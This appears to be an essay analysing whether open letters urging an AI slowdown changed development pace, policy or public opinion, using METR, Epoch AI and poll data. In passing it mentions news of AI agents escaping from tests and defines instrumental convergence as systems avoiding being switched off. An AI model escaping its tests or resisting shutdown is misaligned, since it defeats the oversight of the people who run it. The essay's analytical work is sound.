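Two of the letter's signatories have since moved closer to calling for actual limits. By early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was hoping for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). On 22 November he proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until researchers reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no figure or starting date, according to 凤凰网. Altman endorsed the idea. A week later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

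Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

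Amodei signed the letter, and the six-week delay did slow his company's development. But he says the time is mainly for better security and alignment, and the letter didn't ask companies to do anything. OpenAI's two-week partial pause in the summer was explained by the breach and the abilities of its next model. No public evidence shows that the letter caused either company to change its schedule.

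Agreement between companies has proved harder. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. In October he explained to staff three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that efforts to get every developer to accept the same method would face a "reality check".

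### Money for safety, and money for AI

An earlier letter may have had the most measurable result. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a mild appeal for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and within days Musk gave the institute $10 million. The institute's grants paid for some of the first academic projects on AI safety. But Musk had attended the conference that produced the letter, so the conference or a conversation there may have persuaded him, and researchers then learned from the letter what the money was for.

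Some critics think that warnings mostly raise money for the companies that issue them, because a product that might end civilization must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. Altman described an early version of this in 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, and might have done more than anyone to speed up AGI. This was Altman's opinion, posted partly to tease, but he was there when OpenAI was started.

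The case is weaker for recent letters. AI investment soared after the pause letter, but ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, is a much better explanation. Meta spent tens of billions on AI while LeCun mocked talk of extinction. Basu relates that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning needn't be an advertisement. By 2026 investors had revenue to look at, and a letter asking the government for a way to slow the product down seems a poor way to attract them.

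Warnings may still do harm in a subtler way. A government that hears both that AI will decide the balance of power and that AI is dangerous may act only on the first claim. Trump's reply to Amodei suggests this can happen.

### Promises that would cost more

A commenter on thezvi's post argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, and that this one was aimed at a government that did not want to share control of AI. An earlier case at Google supports this argument. In 2018 several thousand Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

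In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back, and he returned within days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them all jobs and because they wanted to continue their work under Altman.

A conditional pledge would use the same mechanism for a slowdown. Each employee would promise to stop certain work, such as training models that design their successors, once a stated share of colleagues at every leading company had made the same promise. Until then, signers could continue the work and the organizers could keep their names secret. In a coordination game, this could be enough, because employees willing to stop if others did would learn that enough others were willing too. In a prisoner's dilemma, some would sign and then keep working.

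The July letter gives a sense of how far away that is. If the threshold were 30% of staff, and Trask's figures are roughly right, Anthropic would need three times as many people as signed the letter, OpenAI nine times and Google DeepMind about 15 times. Those staff would also have to accept something much more demanding than a request to Washington. No company would be waiting to hire them, as Microsoft was for OpenAI's staff in 2023, so somebody might need to fund their salaries.

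Executives could also make conditional promises. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to get Hassabis to say publicly that he would stop if the other laboratories did. Hassabis said something close to that in January 2026. There is no sign that the hunger strike prompted his statement, and no one has put the promise into a contract.

Employees who want to try a walkout may not have long. According to Kahn, OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did. If that ratio keeps rising, a walkout will slow the company less each year.

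## The measured pace of AI development before and after the letters

If a letter had slowed AI development, some measure of that development should have dropped below its earlier trend. Researchers publish several such measures, and most kept rising at least as fast after each letter as before. Two fell below their earlier trends, one for about a year after the 2023 pause letter and the other from mid-2025.

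### The measures

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and gives AI agents the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each agent, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success can also differ between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed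 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Epoch AI estimates training compute from a developer's chips and training time when it can. Otherwise it often infers compute from test scores, and it found that these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Measure | Early 2023 | Autumn 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, in operations | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 5 × 10²⁶ in July; 9.4 × 10²⁶ from September (GPT-6 Astra) |
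| Longest time horizon METR had measured | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours in July (Claude Mythos Preview); up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
| Capital spending per quarter by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $35 billion | About $113 billion | About $185 billion |

The first two spending figures come from the companies' accounts. The third is one-fourth of what they plan to spend in 2026, as listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But spending responds slowly because the largest data centers take about two years to build, so a company that stopped training today would still be paying for buildings it had already ordered.

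By mid-2025, Epoch AI had also counted 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It estimated that at least 14 of them took more computing to train than GPT-4, some only slightly more. None of those 14 was public when the pause letter appeared.

### The gap a real pause would leave

Researchers who can't run an experiment often use an interrupted time series to test whether an event changed a trend. They fit the trend using only data from before the event, project it forward and compare the projection with what happened. For a quantity y that grows by a steady percentage, the equation is:

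log y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

T is the date of the letter, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The growth rate before the letter is b, a sudden jump or drop is c, and a lasting change in the growth rate is d. If companies paused for six months and then resumed their earlier pace, the later data would run parallel to the old trend but below it, so c would be negative and d close to zero.

The size of the drop depends on how fast the quantity was growing. If it doubles every M months, a halt of H months leaves it below trend by a factor of 2 to the power H/M. Six months without progress would have these effects:

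| Measure | Doubling time | Shortfall after a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, long-run trend since 2019 | 7 months | 1.8 times |
| Time horizon, trend since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.6 times |
| Time horizon, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 3.2 times |
| Training compute of leading models | 5.2 months | 2.2 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 1.6 times |

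*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest time-horizon estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the rates for training compute and chips.

Some of these gaps would be hard to detect. METR (2026) warns that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around an estimate of about 12. An error that large would hide a shortfall by a factor of 1.8.

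The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A halt in development might therefore show up across several models even if no single model's result was conclusive. It would be harder to detect if the companies spent the six months collecting chips and ideas and then caught up.

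### The slow year after the 2023 letter

The pause letter called for a six-month halt to training, and no public model clearly stronger than GPT-4 appeared in those six months. None of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came out in that period either. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and no public evidence contradicts him. Taken alone, these facts might suggest that the industry had paused.

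METR's data make the case more awkward. Four OpenAI models from before the letter have time horizons: 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 for GPT-3, 36 for GPT-3.5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. A line fitted to them doubles about every 7.7 months. Extending it gives these projections for the models that followed:

| Model | Projected horizon | Measured horizon | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-4, November 2023 | 5.3 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.5 times |
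| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 7.6 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.9 times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.5 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 10.4 minutes | 11 minutes | None |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 13.3 minutes | 19 minutes | None |

At this rate of growth, a six-month halt would leave a 1.7-fold shortfall. The measured shortfall reached 1.9-fold about a year after the letter, roughly when the effects of a halt in training would have reached the public. This is the best statistical evidence that the companies paused, but it is weak.

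Four models are very few for fitting a trend, and the error on each later reading is as large as the shortfall. The three oldest readings also come from an earlier set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combines old and new readings in the same way, but it also shows that changing the tasks cut the estimate for the November version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the flat stretch at around four minutes more striking, because even a modest gain in ability should have shown up, and the quick recovery in 2024 less impressive.

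The companies' activity is better evidence than the curve. Google was training Gemini during the six months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest version, which Google announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 2.4 times as many as GPT-4. At the usual fivefold growth per year, a record run in that month would have taken about 6.8 × 10²⁵. Gemini fell short of that by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the factor of 2.2 that a six-month halt would have left and well within the error of the estimates. METR published no time horizon for that model, so its series for 2023 and 2024 omits the largest known training run of the period.

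Release dates are also weak evidence of compliance, because companies test and adjust a model for months after training it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A stronger model released in June 2023 might have finished training before the letter and so complied with it, and a company could have trained one all summer in defiance of the letter and not released it until 2024.

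OpenAI's usual release schedule is enough to explain Altman's statement. The gaps between GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about 15, 22 and 12 months, so there was little reason to expect a successor to GPT-4 within six months, even without the letter. If OpenAI did hold off for a while, it was probably because it wasn't ready to start the next large training run. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead".

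### Faster progress after October 2025

The effect of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is easier to test because more models came out before and after it. Two months earlier, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that models' time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year. If GPT-5's horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes had kept doubling at that rate, the best models would have reached about 9 hours in early February 2026 and 12 hours in early April. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

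If progress had stopped on the day of the statement, the horizon would have stayed near 5.3 hours. That is the bottom of the error range for Opus 4.6, and stronger models followed. This continued progress rules out a large slowdown in the models that METR could test. It doesn't show that anyone rejected the signatories' request, because they wanted a ban on superintelligence rather than a halt to all new models.

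Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a similar result. GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025. The index had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. At that rate, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 168, or about 161 with a six-month halt. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

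Progress at Anthropic may have sped up even more. METR estimated that the company had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

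### A stall in training compute

One measure, the size of the largest known training run, did fall far behind its trend. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest. Our World in Data now lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The record grew 1.9 times in the 14 months between the two models, whereas fivefold annual growth would have raised it 6.5 times. It is short of the trend by a factor of 3.5, which is more than a six-month halt would cause.

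The 14-month stall began about three months before the October 2025 statement, so the statement did not start it. Capability rose faster than usual throughout the stall. Some of the stall may reflect missing data, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure.

Companies have also found other ways to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people in early 2025, added to doubts about making the first stage of training ever larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of its models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, several of the strongest models used less than a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. A treaty that capped only the largest runs would have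 missed most of that progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is close to an interrupted time series analysis of the whole period. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. On three measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems, showed no acceleration. The only clear break since 2023 is therefore a speedup in late 2024, about 18 months after the pause letter.

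### Too soon to judge the letter of July 2026

Little more than four months have passed since the employees' letter, and companies did much of the work on the autumn's models before it appeared. Both records, GPT-6 Astra's for compute and Claude Fable 5.2's on the capabilities index, were set after the letter.

The time horizons are harder to interpret because METR changed its tasks again. If April's 16 hours had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 67 hours by 20 November, about 2.5 times METR's best result of 27 hours for a public model. That gap isn't clear evidence of a slowdown, because the new tasks are harder and the old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months isn't clear evidence of a change either, because it lies between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for the period since 2023 and 2.9 months for the period since 2024.

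The pauses companies have announced are too short to detect. OpenAI's two-week partial pause would have left the time horizon 9% below trend even if it had stopped all progress everywhere. On the same generous assumption, Anthropic's six-week delay would leave it 23% below trend, but not until 2027, because the delay affects a model Anthropic has yet to train.

Even if progress slowed this winter, the timing alone wouldn't show that the letter caused it. The Hugging Face breach and the American restrictions on some models came in the same few months, and Axios traced the momentum for a slowdown to a series of disclosures that began in April.

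There is no comparison group for measuring the letter's effect, because every leading company received it at the same time. The nearest substitute is to compare companies by how many of their employees signed. Anthropic had by far the largest share of signatories, yet its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A letter that restrained companies would produce the opposite pattern, though Anthropic's revenue is probably a much better explanation for its faster growth.

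### Slowdowns with other causes

Chip supply has changed the pace of AI development far more visibly than any letter. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and companies rushed to answer ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5 times a year. At the earlier rate, quarterly sales would have been 5.8 times larger after two years. Growth probably slowed because the first rush had ended and factories couldn't keep multiplying their output, though someone could mistake the slowdown for a delayed effect of the pause letter.

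More slowdowns of this kind may be coming. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because later runs with newer chips and methods overtake them. Companies may reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI also expects that the leading laboratories will eventually use so much of the world's AI computing that their share can't keep rising, and their computing will grow only as fast as total chip production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up that production would be very expensive.

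Export controls are easier to study than letters because they apply only to some countries, so researchers can compare Chinese and American chip purchases before and after the controls began. A letter addressed to the whole industry allows no such comparison. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72% of the world's AI computing since then has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The controls explain only part of that gap, because American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese companies anyway. Trade data also suggest that smugglers evaded the controls by moving about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*.

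### Effects too small to see

A letter could slow AI development without the effect showing in the data for some time. Suppose the July 2026 letter slowed progress by one-fifth, so that the time horizon doubled every 4.5 months instead of every 3.6. The horizon would now be about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, a difference well within METR's margin of error. It would take 18 months for the horizon to fall to half of what it would otherwise have been, so even a slowdown this large might not show until early 2028.

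Companies could also hide a slowdown or a speedup in models they don't release. And growth might have been even faster without a letter. If letters had cut Anthropic's pace from 2.5 times its rate before October 2025 to twice that rate, they would have slowed it by a fifth, but every chart would still show an acceleration. Public data neither rule this out nor support it. They do show that no general six-month halt followed any letter, except perhaps in 2023, and even then the largest known training run of the year went ahead.

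## Interviews, polls and experiments on expert appeals

Two students asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed, and hardly any of those who answered had expected a pause. For their MIT class paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the students emailed 143 signatories: the first hundred with public addresses, plus nearly all those connected with MIT. They heard back from 37 and spoke to 21 of them.

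Several signatories disliked the letter they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get attention from regulators and the public. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said the roboticist Alan Winfield. Others wanted to help developers who were under pressure to hurry. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A few wanted a pause much longer than six months. James Koppel thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

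Most of these signatories say a pause was not their aim, so people who say the letter failed because nobody paused are judging it by a different standard. It did fairly well by the signatories' own aims, since newspapers covered it widely and European lawmakers cited it. But attention is an easy aim to meet, because a letter can get it without changing anything. The drafters did ask for a pause, and executives who learn that signatories don't expect what they request may find the next request easier to ignore.

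The interviews are also weak evidence of what people hoped for when they signed. Most took place in late April and early May 2023, when it was already clear that no leading laboratory had announced a pause, and people can easily say afterward that they never expected one. About three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and the two admit to "unabashed sampling bias".

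### Polls on pausing and banning AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the share who want to stop it depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the clearest example, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution on AI, asked likely voters about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by a similar margin.

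YouGov and Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled on a six-month pause within weeks of the 2023 letter. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress polled on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, Common Dreams reported. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

| Pollster | Date and American sample | Proposal | For | Against |
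|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Early April 2023, 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, citing the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023, a third of 1,000 adults | The same question | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov | The same dates, another third | Six-month pause, citing the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov | The same dates, the last third | Six-month pause, without mentioning the letter | 57% | 22% |
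| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | Pause, citing technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same poll | Temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% | 25% |

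YouGov's original question got 69% support in one sample and 61% in another a few days later, where respondents had first answered questions about several ways humanity might end. An eight-point gap between identical questions is a reason for caution about small differences between polls. Mentioning legal force may also lower support. In a 2023 poll included in a collection by AI Impacts, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it.

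When polls let people choose between stopping and slowing AI development, more choose slowing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference that month. Some of the 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar bill would probably have chosen a milder option if the pollster had offered one.

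Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. In October 2026 over half of American voters opposed companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). A year earlier, just under two-thirds of 2,000 American adults polled by the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. The institute released the poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", basing the figure on the 5% who supported the current unregulated development. That stretches the result. In the same poll, 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

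### Opinion before and after the events of 2026

Three polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI was advancing too quickly, and by chance their timing allows a comparison of opinion around OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter. At the end of May, 65% said it was (YouGov, 2026). In a second YouGov (2026) poll of 1,559 adults on 25–27 July, after the disclosure but before the letter, 63% said so. After both events, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

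Neither the breach nor the letter visibly changed this figure. YouGov's margin of error was 3.3 points, so its poll could have missed a shift of less than about five points, and AP-NORC uses different methods. The figure also had little room to rise. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast in May could have become much more alarmed by August without changing their answer.

Answers to other questions were also stable over that summer. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% did in September. Even after months of news about agents escaping from tests, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%), according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

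The larger change came earlier, as that 55% was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup (2026), asking about harm in general, recorded 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Americans became less worried about AI in the two years after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and then the worry returned. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence came out during the later rise, but much of the fear about jobs also arose then, and these polls can't separate their effects.

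### Treaties, and opinion outside the United States

Pollsters have asked much less about treaties. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, a weaker result than for most domestic rules. CISSM (2025), a research center at the University of Maryland, found bipartisan majority support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Neither question tested support for a treaty limiting frontier AI, which would have to include China and probably let inspectors into American data centers.

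For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults through a RAND panel in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or higher. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable systems, respondents chose multinational and public-private partnerships more often than the other named options. This suggests that wanting to lead does not rule out wanting to share control. But "none of the above" was more popular than any named option, and respondents may have imagined a multinational partnership made up entirely of allies.

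Opinion in Britain looks similar. In a January 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than people. By contrast, in a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and some people may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. People can also like AI products and still want a limit on superintelligence. Even so, Chinese leaders probably face less public pressure to slow AI development than American leaders do.

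### What researchers and officials think

AI researchers are more divided than the open letters suggest. In late 2023, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. Respondents split almost evenly over whether slower or faster progress would be better for humanity, so a researcher can take the danger seriously and still oppose a pause.

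*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to look for them.

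Both surveys came before AI began doing much of the laboratories' own research, and opinion may have shifted since. Officials' views are even less well documented. In 2022 and 2023 surveys, most American local officials supported government oversight of AI, but many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it.

### Experiments with warnings

No published trial appears to have shown a real AI letter, with its signatories, to a randomly chosen group and compared them with people who did not see it. The closest is YouGov's April 2023 test of three question wordings. Support for a pause was 61% when the question cited the letter and 57% when it did not. With about 333 people in each group, a gap of up to seven points could easily arise by chance. Reliably detecting a real four-point effect would take roughly 2,400 people per group. Many people who read the version without the letter had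 presumably heard about the letter in the news, which would shrink any difference.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, found a much larger effect that April. It showed 300 Americans news items about AI risk, some of which featured supporters of the pause. The share who said laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%. It reached 54% after participants saw a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, but support fell after a Fox News item. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning may give the answer they think the researchers want.

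The best experiments on AI warnings used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three trials run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw none. The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

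This weakens the complaint by Bender, Gebru and others that the pause letter distracted people from those harms, at least as a claim about the public. It doesn't show whether legislators or journalists have limited attention to divide. Hoes and Gilardi also had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines in one style, so they tested the message without the names that give a letter its authority. They included questions about signing a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only what people believed about AI's risks and benefits. It also gives no later measurement, so the effect might have faded within a day.

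A talk may persuade people more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares answers from the same people before and after an event at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The 60% was probably nine people out of 15, because the reported odds against chance, 512 to 1, match nine changes in one direction and none in the other. This was a small group, and its members had chosen to attend. The few self-described experts who changed their minds became less worried.

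Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction has not led to sustained public action. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, based partly on a message test with 1,063 people. That may well be better for building a movement, but people who mobilize over jobs may be satisfied by a law that protects jobs and leaves frontier training alone.

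### Consensus and trust

Outside AI, researchers have tested expert appeals much more thoroughly. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which people learned how many scientists agree about climate change, vaccines or genetically modified food. The information raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

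Such effects can last. In 2021 Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told half of about 2,100 Czechs that 90% of doctors trusted the covid vaccines. Most people had guessed a much lower number. Vaccination rose by about four percentage points among those who got the information, and the difference persisted for nine months. AI letters lack two advantages this message had. The doctors agreed with one another, whereas AI researchers are split over the pace of development. People persuaded by the message could also act on it right away by getting vaccinated, but citizens persuaded that AI is moving too fast can't slow a training run.

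Scientists who take sides may lose trust. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) told some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters then trusted the journal less, and their requests for its covid articles fell by more than a third, while Biden supporters' trust barely rose. Advocacy on an issue seems safer than endorsing a candidate. In a 2017 trial with 1,235 Americans, John Kotcher and colleagues found that a climate scientist who urged action lost credibility only when he recommended building nuclear power plants.

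Opinion on AI is not yet very partisan. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can control it. That could change if Trump keeps calling attempts to limit AI a conspiracy. The employees who signed the 2026 letter may also face distrust, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might find a warning from staff more honest than one from a chief executive, or they might distrust both.

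### From opinion to policy to pace

A letter can slow AI through public opinion only if it changes people's minds, their views change policy, and the policy changes what companies do. Nearly all the experiments above test only the first step.

Political scientists disagree about how well, if at all, the second step works. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. After accounting for the preferences of the wealthy and of organized interests, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics reply that average and wealthy Americans want the same thing on most issues, so it is hard to tell whose preferences influence policy.

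AI policy so far fits the pessimistic view. In August 2023, 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. More than three years later, no federal law slows it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing Sanders's call to halt the technology, though Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna supported limits on building data centers.

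The politicians may be reading voters correctly. In 2023, when half the country supported a pause, 72% told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. People can favor a policy for years without changing their vote over it. It is easier to organize against a data center because it has a specific location. Local refusals might eventually slow AI by limiting where companies can build, but that would be due more to neighbors' objections than to any open letter.

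Polls and interviews cannot measure the third step, and the evidence for it comes from policies such as the chip export controls.

Letters might also work without changing public opinion. Reiner's idea of giving cautious companies cover would work if just a few executives felt freer to delay a model, and a minister might act on a letter most voters had never heard of. The people who could slow frontier AI probably number in the hundreds, too few for a national poll to measure, and no known experiment has tested how they respond to a letter.
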